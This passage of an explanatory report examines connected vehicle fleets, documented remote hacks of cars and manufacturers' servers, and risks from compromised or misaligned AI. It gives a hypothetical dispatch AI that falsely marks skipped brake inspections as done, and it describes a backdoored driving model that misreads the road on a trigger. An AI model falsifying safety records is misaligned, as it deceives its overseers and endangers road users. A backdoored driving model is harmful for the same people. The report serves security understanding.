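# Connected vehicle fleets and the risk of physical harm from compromised or misaligned AI

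## How are vehicles controlled from a distance?

A connected vehicle is a car, van, truck or bus that uses its own mobile network connection to exchange data with servers run by its manufacturer or operator. Depending on the vehicle, those servers can unlock the doors, start or disable the engine, replace software, or send a driverless taxi across town. A fleet is all the vehicles that one manufacturer, operator or service can reach from the same central systems. The worry is that a person or an AI in control of those systems could act on many vehicles at once.

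Most new cars are now connected. Berg Insight, an analyst firm cited by the trade site I-Connect007, found that 83 per cent of cars shipped in 2025 had a built-in connection. At the end of that year, 338.0 million cars worldwide had an active one, and the firm expects 583.1 million by the end of 2030. Single manufacturers hold a large share. According to Berg Insight's *Number of Connected Cars with Embedded OEM Telematics Systems* (2025), Toyota had close to 29 million connected cars at the end of 2024, and General Motors and BMW had more than 20 million each.

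A connection lets a server exchange data with the car, but what the server can make the car do depends on the computers between them.

### From the server to the brakes

Remote control of a vehicle begins at the back end, the servers through which a manufacturer or operator communicates with its vehicles. The NIS Cooperation Group, in which EU member states coordinate on cybersecurity, describes a typical back end in its security assessment *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The servers collect data from the vehicles, check the identities of vehicles, drivers and devices, keep a digital copy of each vehicle's state, distribute new software and issue commands.

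A message from the back end travels over the mobile network to the telematics unit, which connects the vehicle to that network. The message then reaches the gateway, an on-board computer that controls which messages pass between the vehicle's connected parts and its control networks. Messages that pass through the gateway reach the CAN bus, a shared internal network over which many electronic control units (ECUs) exchange short messages. An ECU is a small computer that runs one or more functions. For example, one ECU works the door locks and another works the brakes. When an ECU acts on a message, it switches a motor, a valve or a relay to produce physical movement.

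Engineers designed CAN in the 1980s for a closed system, before cars had modems. A plain CAN message has a label for its content but no proof of who sent it, so a control unit will generally act on any well-formed message it receives. Much of the protection therefore depends on the gateway and any defences in front of it. The NIS Cooperation Group considers the control units generally well protected, often with physical fail-safes. It regards the communication systems and the back end as the typical entry points for attackers, largely because they have public-facing interfaces.

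The layout of the car's electronics is also changing. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two designs. In the older one, each function has its own control unit, and CAN networks join the units through a central gateway. Newer "zonal" cars have a few powerful controllers, each running the sensors and motors in its own part of the car and sharing data with one central computer. Zonal cars need less wiring and are easier to update, and the older layout made it hard to apply security measures centrally. The drawback is that more functions now depend on fewer computers, and the central one connects to the outside world through the telematics unit.

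### One door, six checks

Suppose a driver is at work and a neighbour needs a child seat from the driver's parked car. The driver opens the manufacturer's app and taps "unlock". Manufacturers differ in the details, but a typical design checks the request at six points:

1. The phone checks that its user can open it, by fingerprint, face or code, and the app checks for a login.
2. The back end checks that the request belongs to a valid session for a real account.
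3. The back end looks up whether that account has the right to command this particular car.
4. The telematics unit receives the command over the mobile network and checks, by cryptographic means, that it came from the manufacturer's back end and is not an old message sent again.
5. The gateway checks that an unlock is a kind of message that may cross from the connected side to the network with the door locks on it.
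6. The control unit for the doors checks the state of the car, for example that it is stationary, and then runs the lock motor. A confirmation travels back to the phone.

The back end's lookup is the only step that checks whether the user has a right to control this car. Every later check tests whether the command came from the back end and whether the car permits that kind of command. Unless the manufacturer adds separate proof, such as a signature from the owner's phone that the car can verify, the car cannot distinguish any command the owner wanted, such as an unlock or engine start, from one the server issued by mistake or on an intruder's behalf.

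### Four kinds of central control

A remote command is an instruction from the back end that a vehicle carries out with its existing software. Common commands lock and unlock the doors, start and stop the engine, and set charging times. A command takes effect within seconds if the car has signal, or later if the car has none, as in an underground garage. Remote commands can only do what the manufacturer built them to do, so they can't turn the steering wheel unless the manufacturer built a command for that.

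An over-the-air (OTA) update delivers new software or settings over a wireless network and can change what a vehicle is able to do. Sghaier and colleagues give adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as examples of features that a manufacturer can add this way, so an update can reach software that brakes and steers. Updates are slower than commands because the car has to download the new software, and it normally checks a cryptographic signature and then installs the software while parked. Manufacturers also tend to release updates in batches, so updating a whole fleet may take days or weeks.

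Driverless vehicles add central dispatch and remote assistance. Dispatch software assigns trips, picks waiting places and calls cars back to the depot. It can redirect a car within seconds, but the automated driving system, the onboard software that perceives the road and moves the car, still does the driving. In remote assistance, a person in a distant office advises that system when it is stuck or has low confidence in its next move.

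Whether such advice amounts to control is disputed. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says it does not. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company describes assistants who answer specific requests from the car, which can reject their suggestions. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, rejects the distinction between advice and control. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that the important question is whether the car and assistant together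 are safe enough.

The best evidence on practice comes from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on letters to seven US companies in 2026. Remote assistants generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, but Tesla's can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet advice can still lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. Nobody outside the companies knows how often assistants step in, because all seven refused to disclose it.

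Delay limits what a remote assistant can do. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the same distance again while an equally slow reply comes back. May Mobility, another operator, told the senator's office that its worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds. Several companies design their cars to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, when the link fails or lags too much. If the link breaks, these cars should therefore stop rather than drive on out of control, provided they can pull over without remote help.

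The fourth kind of control, through the driving model, is easy to overlook because nobody sends an instruction. A driving model is a trained AI that an automated driving system relies on to turn data from cameras, radar and other sensors into decisions about steering and speed. Every vehicle in the fleet runs a copy, so whoever shapes the model influences how all of them drive. New versions spread as quickly as other OTA updates. Once installed, the model acts in fractions of a second and needs no connection. Cutting the mobile link would therefore block remote commands and dispatchers' instructions, but it would not stop the model from driving.

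Vehicles that share software or a service can also share a fault, and engineers call it a common-mode failure when that fault appears in many of them at once. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars, by then in 15 American cities, that kept meeting situations their software wasn't prepared for. If one car can't handle a situation, every car with the same software version probably can't either. Whether they fail at the same time depends on the trigger. An unusual junction affects them one at a time, while a storm or a city-wide power cut could affect hundreds in the same hour.

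### Scale and severity

Scale is the number of vehicles one action reaches, and severity is how much harm it can do through each one. Unlocking ten million parked cars would cause most owners a nuisance or at worst a theft, while disabling the brakes of a single car on a motorway can kill everyone in it.

Tampering with the wiring of a parked car may cause grave harm, but only to that car and the people around it, and the attacker has to visit each additional car in person. A software flaw in a model is present in every car of that model. In 2015 researchers remotely gained access to the steering and brakes of an unmodified vehicle, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles as a result, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. An attacker who knows of such a flaw still has to find and connect to the vulnerable cars, and can't use the flaw against cars that have been repaired.

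An intruder who controls the back-end servers can send commands to vehicles without exploiting a flaw in any of them, because the servers already hold the list of cars, a working connection to each and the credentials that each car checks for. Sending a command to a hundred thousand cars may take little more effort than sending it to one, unless the manufacturer has built in a limit. An intruder who can send only remote commands might strand drivers or open doors. Being able to issue updates that the cars accept as genuine would be far more dangerous.

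Driverless fleets, where central systems are most closely involved in the driving, are still small. Waymo had 4,000 vehicles on 19 October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It aimed to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, according to the business news outlet 第一财经 (*小马智行：第三季度Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%*, 2026). Another Chinese business site, 虎嗅网, reported that Pony.ai's rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries on 31 July, and that another rival, Baidu's Apollo Go, covered 30 cities by October (*小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？*, 2026).

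Toyota's connected fleet at the end of 2024 was roughly 7,000 times the size of Waymo's in October 2026. For now, the biggest fleets mostly allow shallow control, and the fleets with the deepest control number in the thousands. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because updates can already reach deep into ordinary cars and the driverless fleets are growing fast.

### Compromised and misaligned AI

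An AI system could run in the car as the driving model or at the back end, for instance as dispatch software. In either place, it could cause harm in two ways that call for different defences.

A compromised AI is one that an attacker has altered, taken over or tricked into serving the attacker's ends. One of the top risks identified by the NIS Cooperation Group is that a hostile state could interfere with a driving system during training, so that the finished system drives normally until a particular situation or command makes it misread the road. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. As of January 2026, the group knew of no recorded attack aimed directly at the AI on board a vehicle. Its experts still thought one plausible, and warned that it would be hard to prove or to trace to anyone. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore less reassuring than it would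 be for a crime that is easier to prove, such as car theft.

A misaligned AI pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend, without any attacker being involved. For example, a taxi operator might put an AI in charge of dispatch and train it to maximise completed trips. Because a car in the workshop completes no trips, the AI could learn to keep cars on the road by marking skipped brake inspections as done, even though everyone who built the system wanted the inspections to happen.

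Plain error is a third case, distinct from an attack or a misaligned AI. The Waymo car that passed the school bus had wrong information, and nothing suggests that an attacker had altered its software or that it was pursuing an aim of its own. All three cases may end the same way for people on the road, but they call for different safeguards. A login check or a signature can keep an intruder out. It would not stop the imaginary dispatch AI, which has a legitimate login and whose orders would pass every check between the server and the car.

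## Have outsiders taken control of moving vehicles remotely?

Yes, but every publicly known case was a test by security researchers. They have slowed a Jeep to a crawl on a motorway, braked a moving Tesla and turned the steering wheel of a moving Nissan. In each case they got in through the car's own wireless connections, not the manufacturer's servers. The functions they could control varied greatly by model and, for the Jeep, by speed.

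### The first studies, 2010 and 2011

In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego plugged into the internal network, or CAN bus, of a production car. The messages they sent could falsify the speedometer reading, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. Critics replied that anyone with physical access to the car could cut the brake lines instead.

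The same team accepted the criticism as fair and next looked for ways in that did not require touching the car. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) describes several: mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the music player, Bluetooth and the car's built-in phone connection. The phone connection mattered most because it worked at any distance. The telematics unit, which handled that connection, had a memory-handling error and a faulty check on the caller's identity. Once the researchers controlled the unit, they could send messages on the internal network, which the 2010 study had already shown was enough to work the brakes and engine.

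In a mock theft, the researchers unlocked the car and started it remotely, and an accomplice drove it a short distance forward and back. In another test, two cars more than 1,000 miles apart responded simultaneously to a single command. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime. This was an early sign that one person could send commands to several cars at once, but it did not show that someone could make thousands of cars brake.

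The researchers did not name the model, so outsiders could not count the exposed cars or follow the repair. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) said they believed it was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. The studies also did not settle the argument with the industry. When Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek later took control of a Ford and a Toyota by cable, Toyota replied that its concern was hacking from outside the car and that its systems were robust against it.

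### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

Miller worked at Twitter and Valasek at the security firm IOActive. Their work on the Ford and the Toyota had shown that false messages could also affect steering. This was possible because newer cars could park themselves and correct their position in a lane, which requires a steering unit that acts on messages from other computers.

To show that the same could happen remotely, they compared the designs of many vehicles and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which looked easy to attack. It had several wireless entry points, a simple internal layout and plenty of features that could move the car. It also fitted their budget.

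The weakness was a missing authorisation check, according to *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial cybersecurity. The Jeep's radio, which also handled navigation and the mobile connection, accepted outside commands without checking who sent them. An attacker could reach it by Wi-Fi from within about 100 feet, or over Sprint's mobile network from anywhere it covered in the United States. The radio was connected to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, so no separate network protected the steering and brakes, although getting from the radio's main computer onto those buses took further work.

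The table below shows which vehicle functions responded to the researchers' commands. It draws on the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a public warning issued with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, and on accounts of a demonstration the researchers gave with a Wired reporter at the wheel.

| Speed | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|
| Any speed | Work the door locks, indicators, radio and air conditioning; falsify the rev counter |
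| About 70 mph, in the demonstration | Cut the transmission, so that the car slowed to a crawl |
| About 5–10 mph | Shut down the engine; disable the brakes |
| Low speed, in reverse only | Turn the steering wheel |

The FBI's list covers only some of the functions the researchers reached, and it omits the transmission. *Hackers kill Jeep's brakes whilst it's driving* (Expert Reviews) reports the transmission attack, which is the most worrying because it happened on a public motorway. PBS described cars and lorries speeding past as the reporter tried to pull over. The researchers saved the brake test for an empty lot, where the reporter pumped an unresponsive pedal as the car slid into a ditch, according to a Wired passage quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015).

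Checks inside the car explain most of the limits on the speeds at which the attacks worked. For example, a parking assistant should not turn the wheel at 60 miles per hour, and the Jeep rejected commands to do so. In 2016 Miller and Valasek got past these checks and made the same model turn sharply at speed, accelerate and brake hard. The remote route had been closed by then, so they used a laptop plugged into the car.

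#### How the carrier closed the remote route

The Jeeps were on Sprint's network and could not be reached directly from the open internet. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, pointed out that an attacker needed access to Sprint's network to contact them. Every message to a Jeep's radio over the mobile network passed through equipment that Sprint controlled, so Sprint could block the one type of traffic the attack relied on for all the cars at once. Owners had nothing to install, and they lost nothing because no legitimate service needed that traffic.

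Sprint finished testing the block in one market on 22 July 2015 and extended it nationwide the next day, according to a chronology for the regulator by FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler. The cars' software still had the flaw, however, and someone close enough to use a short-range connection could still exploit it.

#### How 1.4 million vehicles were recalled

Fiat Chrysler already knew about the open connection, which an outside security test had found in January 2014. The company began building improved radios into new cars in July 2014, but owners of older cars did not get a software update until 16 July 2015, eighteen months after the test and nine months after Miller and Valasek first reported the flaw.

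Fiat Chrysler at first treated the update as an optional product improvement. On 21 July, the day Wired published its story, NHTSA asked for a formal safety recall because the flaw gave access to critical controls, a huge number of vehicles had it, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work. The company's committee held that the flaw was not legally a defect but agreed to the recall anyway. The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles with the affected radios, though Valasek and Miller estimated that only hundreds of thousands were vulnerable.

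Fiat Chrysler posted the repair to owners on USB drives rather than sending it over the air. Owners could also download the file or ask a dealer to install it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 38 per cent of the vehicles had been dealt with by the October 2015 filing, 68 per cent by the January 2016 filing, and nearly 99 per cent by the July 2017 filing. If Sprint had been unable to block the traffic, hundreds of thousands of cars would have stayed open to attack from across the country for months after the method became public.

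The lasting change in design was modest. Updated radios refuse outside connections by default, where the old ones had accepted them.

### Tesla in 2016 and 2023

Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, attacked the Tesla Model S in September 2016. The lab's paper *Free-Fall* describes a chain of weaknesses that led from the car's Wi-Fi or mobile connection through several on-board computers, including the gateway, to the CAN bus. The attack worked on parked and moving cars. Fortune (2016) reported that, in a video, the researchers applied the brakes of a moving Model S, ran its wipers and opened its boot. They confirmed the attack on several versions of the Model S, but neither they nor Tesla said how many cars were exposed.

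Tesla sent out a fix over the air within ten days, whereas Fiat Chrysler had taken months and had to send its fix by mail. Tesla also added code signing, which checks the cryptographic signature on new software. According to Zeus News, all Model S and Model X cars received this protection. Tesla had been working on code signing for months and hurried to release it after the lab's report.

The new code signing protection held for less than a year. Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reports that the lab bypassed it and again controlled units of its choice on a Tesla with the latest software. Code signing is still useful because it forced the lab to find new flaws, but the result shows that a single skilled team can get past one new barrier.

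The evidence for a takeover is much weaker in the 2023 research on the Tesla Model 3, though it is often described as one too. The French security firm Synacktiv entered Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for unknown flaws and reports the flaws to manufacturers. Its team broke into both the infotainment system and the gateway, starting from Bluetooth, so an attacker would have to begin near the car. The preparation took about four months, according to the timeline in *Unlocking the Drive* (Berard and Dehors, 2023).

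Accounts differ on what the team could then do to the car. Axios' *Researchers break into Tesla Model 3 at hackathon* (2023) reports that the team opened the doors and front boot while the car was moving. Gizmodo (2023) says the researchers did not work on an actual vehicle, which would mean they could have opened the doors but did not. Tesla maintained that the flaws did not reach any driving functions. The researchers thought they could have gone further but had no proof, according to TechSpot's *Hackers put the triple whammy on a Tesla Model 3* (2023). Without a demonstration, the case counts as a break-in, not as control of a moving car. Tesla had patches on the way within about a week. Those patches were the known remedy, and they did not add a new layer of protection like the one in 2016. No published figure shows how many cars had the flaws.

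### What newer work shows

Contest results since then confirm that well-defended cars can still be hacked. *0 click RCE on Tesla Model 3 through TPMS sensors* (Berard, Imbert and Dehors, 2024) lists Synacktiv's Tesla entries over three years. The team got in by Wi-Fi in 2022 and by Bluetooth in 2023. In January 2024 it got in over the mobile network, the route that had made the Jeep reachable from across a country. It reached the infotainment system and escaped the restricted area meant to contain an intruder there. A few months later it used the wireless tyre-pressure system to take over the control unit that opens the car and authorises it to drive. The team did not demonstrate braking or steering in any of these entries, partly because contestants win by running their own code on a particular computer and do not need to move a car.

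The most serious recent result involves a less expensive car, the 2020 Nissan Leaf. At Black Hat Asia in 2025, the security firm PCAutomotive showed that it could operate one over the internet. The researchers turned the steering wheel while the car was parked and while it was moving, according to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025). They could also lock and unlock the doors, fold the mirrors and, according to EVMagz, intercept conversations in the cabin.

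Sources disagree on whether the hackers could control the Nissan Leaf's brakes. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* lists braking among the functions they controlled, while Centro says explicitly that the attack gave no control of brakes or throttle. Centro's account is more specific and probably correct. Unlike the Jeep attack, this one began over Bluetooth, near the car, and required someone in the car to do something first.

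PCAutomotive dealt with Nissan and its suppliers from August 2023 to September 2024. It is unclear how many Leafs have since been repaired. The car was five model years old by the time of the talk, so the result is better evidence about the cars on the road than about those now on sale.

Some weaknesses are introduced after a car leaves the factory. In July 2026, UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026) reported a flaw in an anti-theft device that dealers, mostly in Southern California, had fitted to at least 2.2 million cars. Someone within Bluetooth range could unlock the doors or stop a parked car from starting, but could not use the device to interfere with a running car. According to DeGeurin's *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (2026), the device's maker learned of the flaw in January 2025 and issued a patch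 on 20 July 2026. Many owners don't know they have the device, so many cars may never get the patch.

### From one test car to a fleet

Researchers usually test one or two cars, and the headlines then refer to millions. How far the results apply to other cars depends on what those cars have in common with the ones tested.

Shared parts are the best reason to take the risk seriously. The Jeep's radio was also in Ram pickups, Dodge sports cars and Chrysler saloons, and within three weeks of the first recall Fiat Chrysler had to add 7,810 Jeep Renegades. The anti-theft device was in Hondas, Toyotas, Mazdas and Fords. In 2025 researchers disclosed flaws in Bluetooth software that several carmakers use, and showed that they could be exploited on infotainment units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda.

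Cars with radios from the same supplier do not always share the same flaw. Harman, which made the Jeep's radio, also supplied Audi, Bentley and Volkswagen. NHTSA investigated and found that those companies' units did not have the Jeep's problem, according to CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio*. Audi had put its online services on separate hardware, with a gateway between them and the rest of the car.

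Shared parts also help an attacker break into vehicles more than they help the attacker control them. A pickup and a sports car may have the same radio, but their brakes and steering can respond to different messages and apply different checks. According to the regulator's summary of its inquiry, reposted as *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, an intruder would have to break into the radio and, as a separate task, work out how each control unit behaves. Miller and Valasek did that for the Jeep Cherokee, which they had chosen because it looked easy to attack. Checkoway and colleagues saw signs that an attack on one model could work on others from the same manufacturer, but did not test this.

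The need for a connection also limits remote attacks. A car with no signal is out of reach, a short-range attack has to start near each car, and a carrier may be able to block a long-range attack within days. The demonstrations therefore support the claim that one flaw can expose every car with the same parts and software much more strongly than the claim that an attacker could use such a flaw to crash all those cars together. Nobody has publicly shown an attack controlling the brakes or steering of even two cars at once.

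### Is there a malicious case?

No malicious remote takeover of a vehicle's steering, brakes or acceleration is on public record. NHTSA made the most systematic search for one after researchers remotely hacked a Jeep. It examined 30 reports of thefts or odd behaviour that owners believed or suspected hackers had caused, and could not confirm hacking in any of them. Most concerned features such as the radio or the air conditioning. Three involved stalled engines and one involved sudden acceleration, but none matched the steering and braking effects the researchers had demonstrated.

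Of those 30 reports, 26 came in after the Wired article. Drivers evidently did not think of hacking until they had read about it, and a single sabotaged car could pass for one with a mechanical fault. A few attacks might therefore have gone unnoticed, though an attack on hundreds of cars at once would be much harder to miss. The absence of known attacks may be due as much to a lack of motive as to any defence. A thief has no reason to crash the car, and Checkoway and colleagues thought theft and eavesdropping more plausible uses of their methods than mass sabotage.

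## What can be done to a whole fleet through the manufacturer's servers?

Someone who breaks into a manufacturer's servers can usually do whatever the owner's app can do, to any car connected to those servers. That generally means finding the car, unlocking it, and starting or stopping its engine. Since 2022, security researchers have gained this kind of control over cars from a dozen brands, but none of the researchers has publicly demonstrated steering or braking a car this way.

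### Why the servers matter more than a flaw in one car

Someone who breaks into the manufacturer's servers doesn't need a weakness in the cars, because the manufacturer has already given those servers permission to command every connected car. The attacks on the Jeep, the Teslas and the Nissan Leaf each relied on a weakness in the car, and a thief who wanted to exploit the anti-theft device that UC San Diego examined had to come within Bluetooth range of each car.

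Whatever hardware a car contains, it connects to servers that have to be reachable from the internet, as security researcher Shubham Shah (2026) points out in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*. Owners' phones need to reach those servers from anywhere. Dealers, support staff and outside suppliers need access too, often through their own websites, and a mistake in any of those websites may be enough to let an intruder in.

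One of the best-known series of car hacks began by accident, with electric scooters. In *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, Sam Curry recalls visiting the University of Maryland with friends in autumn 2022 and trying out the app for the scooters parked around campus. All the scooters sounded their horns and switched on their headlights for 15 minutes. The group then realised that nearly every car built in the previous five years had similar remote functions, and spent the next few months looking for ways to access those functions.

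The number of cars an intruder can command depends on the kind of access they have. If a flaw opens only one customer's account at a time, the intruder must repeat the attack for each car, although software can automate this. A single administrator's account may cover every car.

### What researchers have reached since 2022

Curry posted the first results on Twitter in November 2022 and published a full account in January 2023. Curry has since written *Hacking Kia* (2024) and *Hacking Subaru* (2025) with colleagues, and *Hacking Two Automakers* (2026) with Shah. The table below draws on these accounts and on Shah's account of related work in Australia.

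| Published | Vehicles and regions in reach | Main functions | Time to repair | Evidence of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to January 2023 | Connected cars from nine brands, including Honda, Nissan, Hyundai and Ford; about 15.5 million devices, mostly in vehicles, run by the tracking firm Spireon; countries not listed | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop the engine (varied by brand); block the starter on some Spireon vehicles | Under 24 hours at one firm; unpublished for most | No known cases |
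| September 2024 | Most recent Kias in the US range, and some older ones | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop the engine, horn and lights; cameras on some models | About nine weeks | Kia found none |
| January 2025 | Almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop the engine | 16 hours | None, according to Curry |
| November 2026, US work | Connected cars from two unnamed manufacturers in several regions; full test in the United States only | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop the engine | About two hours | No information |
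| November 2026, Australian work | Connected cars from an unnamed manufacturer in Australia | Lock, unlock, horn, engine functions | Unknown | No information |

#### Suppliers

The largest number in the table, 15.5 million, is for Spireon, which sells devices that track and manage vehicles. Curry's team gained administrator access to the system behind all of them. The system could only locate some vehicles, but on others it could also block the starter, so that the vehicle would not start the next time someone tried. Authorised users have the same function. Spireon's customers included police forces and ambulance services. To demonstrate their access, the researchers got themselves invited to manage a US police department's fleet, which let them track all of its vehicles. Curry does not report sending commands to Spireon vehicles, so 15.5 million is the number of devices an administrator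 could reach, not the number tested.

A supplier can also expose several carmakers at once. One weakness in SiriusXM's connected services affected Honda, Acura, Nissan and Infiniti, according to The Record's *Ferrari, BMW, Rolls Royce, Porsche and more fix vulnerabilities*. The researchers needed only a car's identification number, which is visible through the windscreen on most cars. For Hyundai and Genesis, they needed the owner's email address. Paul Roberts, the founder of the news site The Security Ledger, testified about these results to the US Congress.

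Curry's team demonstrated less control at other companies on his list. The flaw at Toyota's finance arm exposed customers' loan details but gave no control over cars. At BMW, the team could access any application as any employee, but stopped and reported the problem before finding out what that would allow. Headlines that group these companies together therefore overstate how many companies' cars the team could control.

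#### Dealers

In June 2024 the team, which had already found flaws at Kia in the first round, found another in the website that dealers use to hand new cars over to buyers. The site accepted outsiders as dealers. Starting from a number plate, the researchers could take control of a car in about 30 seconds, whether or not its owner subscribed to Kia's connected services. They built a tool to demonstrate this and tried it on a locked rental car, but never released it.

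At 30 seconds per car, an attacker taking over cars one at a time could reach 2,880 a day. Software could work on several at once, but the extra traffic would make Kia more likely to notice. Such an attack could reach a great many cars without ever reaching the whole fleet in the same minute, which matters if the attacker wants disruption rather than theft.

Curry writes that the method worked on almost any Kia made after 2013, but access varied across the models listed in the post. The researchers could locate and unlock every listed model from 2022 to 2025. They had no access to many of the 2018 models and could locate but not control several others. Newer cars were more exposed because they had more remote functions to misuse.

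#### Staff

In November 2024, Curry tested Subaru's customer app, failed to get past its checks and concluded that it seemed properly secured. Shah then noticed a separate website for Subaru employees, where a faulty password reset let the pair take over a staff account. The account let them look up almost any connected Subaru in three countries by the owner's surname and postcode. With a friend's permission, they added themselves to her car as authorised users and unlocked it while she watched.

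The staff website also held a year of location history for each car, accurate to within five metres. The history for the parent's car contained about 1,600 points.

Curry thought the password flaw was unremarkable and that the more serious problem was how much an ordinary employee could see and do. A young worker in Texas could look up a Californian customer's billing details as part of a normal day without setting off an alarm. Even with the password reset fixed, anyone who had or controlled a real staff login would still have had the same access.

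#### Login servers

In the most recent case, two manufacturers ran their customer logins on identity software from ForgeRock, now part of Ping Identity. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an administration console on the login servers still had its factory password. ForgeRock tells customers to remove or protect that console before they start using the system. Once inside, Shah and Curry could create a valid session for any customer account on the affected servers.

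The back end's lookup is normally the only check on whether a user may command a particular car, and it relies on the login servers to identify the user. An intruder who controls those servers can therefore pass the check as any user. The researchers took over a test account, unlocked the linked car and started its engine while the owner stood beside it.

Reports of this case give different dates because they describe two pieces of work. The US tests took place in early 2026, in February according to The Hacker News (2026), and the Australian research followed in July. The researchers published both on 7 November 2026.

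In Australia, Shah and Curry started with an internal staff tool that was open to the internet. It let them look up customers and add themselves to accounts, but it could not send commands to cars. Because of that limit, they spent another two weeks on the manufacturer's login system before they found a weakness that let them take over accounts and unlock cars.

Shah's title refers to "most of the world", but the two accounts cover cars in Australia, the United States and Canada. The full US attack worked on servers with customers in several regions, so the wider claim is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. Both manufacturers asked to remain anonymous, and the researchers agreed because they didn't want to draw security staff away from other work. Owners therefore can't find out whether their cars were exposed, and outsiders can't estimate how many were.

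### Repairs are fast, but they cover one route

A flaw in a server is easier to repair than a flaw in a car because the company can fix it once for everyone, without asking owners to do anything. Subaru fixed its flaw in 16 hours, and the two unnamed manufacturers fixed theirs in about two hours. Fiat Chrysler needed months to get its USB repair into most of the recalled vehicles.

Kia was slower. On 11 June 2024 it received the researchers' report that a number plate was enough to unlock a car. It announced a fix nine weeks later, on 14 August, after four reminders.

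A quick repair fixes only the flaw that someone has reported. Kia had a second serious flaw within two years of the first. The Australian work came months after the two manufacturers had fixed their login servers in the United States and, according to The Hacker News, involved the same brands. Curry expects such flaws to keep appearing because any change to a company's code can introduce a new one.

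### Would anyone have noticed an attack?

There is no public record of anyone using these flaws maliciously. Kia told the researchers that nobody had exploited its flaw, and Curry reports the same of Subaru's. Creative Collaboration's *SiriusXM hack unlocks, starts cars* (2022) reports that the carmakers and SiriusXM said the 2022 weakness had led to no mishaps. There is no such assurance for the 2026 case. Mascellino notes that neither account reports abuse or says whether the researchers looked for it.

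Owners would have trouble detecting these intrusions themselves. The Kia method produced no notification, and Subaru's system did not notify the researchers' friend when new users joined her account and unlocked her car. In the 2026 case, the owner stayed logged in to the app while the researchers could send the account's alerts to their own phone. An owner who found their car unlocked in the morning would probably assume they had forgotten to lock it.

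The best evidence is therefore in the companies' own server logs, which record who requested what. A company that kept good logs could search them for one account accessing many unrelated cars, and Kia's assurance may well rest on such a search. But none of the companies has published how it checked, and each had a reason to want a reassuring answer. Their assurances are decent evidence against large-scale abuse, which would have left unusual logs and thousands of puzzled owners, but much weaker evidence that nobody ever used one of these flaws to follow or rob a particular person.

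### What remote commands cannot do

None of these results include steering or braking, mainly because remote commands can only trigger functions the manufacturer has built. These manufacturers had built apps for finding, opening and warming up a parked car, so an intruder who took over the app's functions could do only those things. In the Kia list, for example, a car without remote start could not be started remotely, whoever controlled the account.

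The "engine stop" command also appears less dangerous than its name suggests. In the 2026 test, the researchers unlocked a parked car, started it, stopped it and locked it again. None of the published accounts describes stopping a car that someone was driving. In most cars, the command is meant to end a remote start, and driving away still requires a key or its digital equivalent.

These limits make a fleet-wide crash through ordinary app commands very unlikely. They protect individuals less, because someone who knows where a person parks every night and can open the car is dangerous even without control of the brakes.

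An intruder could also have used some of the systems in the 2022 research to cause trouble without moving a vehicle. They could have used Spireon's system to send police and ambulance crews to false addresses. A flaw at Reviver, which makes digital number plates, let the researchers reach every customer's account. According to Curry, an intruder could have marked any of those cars as stolen, which would have changed the plate's display and informed the authorities. In both cases the danger comes from people acting on false information, so no safety check in the car would catch it.

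Steering and braking are missing from these findings partly because the researchers stopped once they could prove access and report it. Going further on a production system could have hurt someone. At Mercedes-Benz they reached hundreds of internal applications, including servers that build software and systems that communicate with customers' vehicles, but nothing in Curry's account shows that they could have altered the software in a car. Spireon's system did allow an administrator to replace the software on its tracking devices, though the team did not try it. Malicious updates could do things the app cannot, but the published break-ins do not show how often an intruder in the back end could send one.

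### Counting flaws is not counting hacked cars

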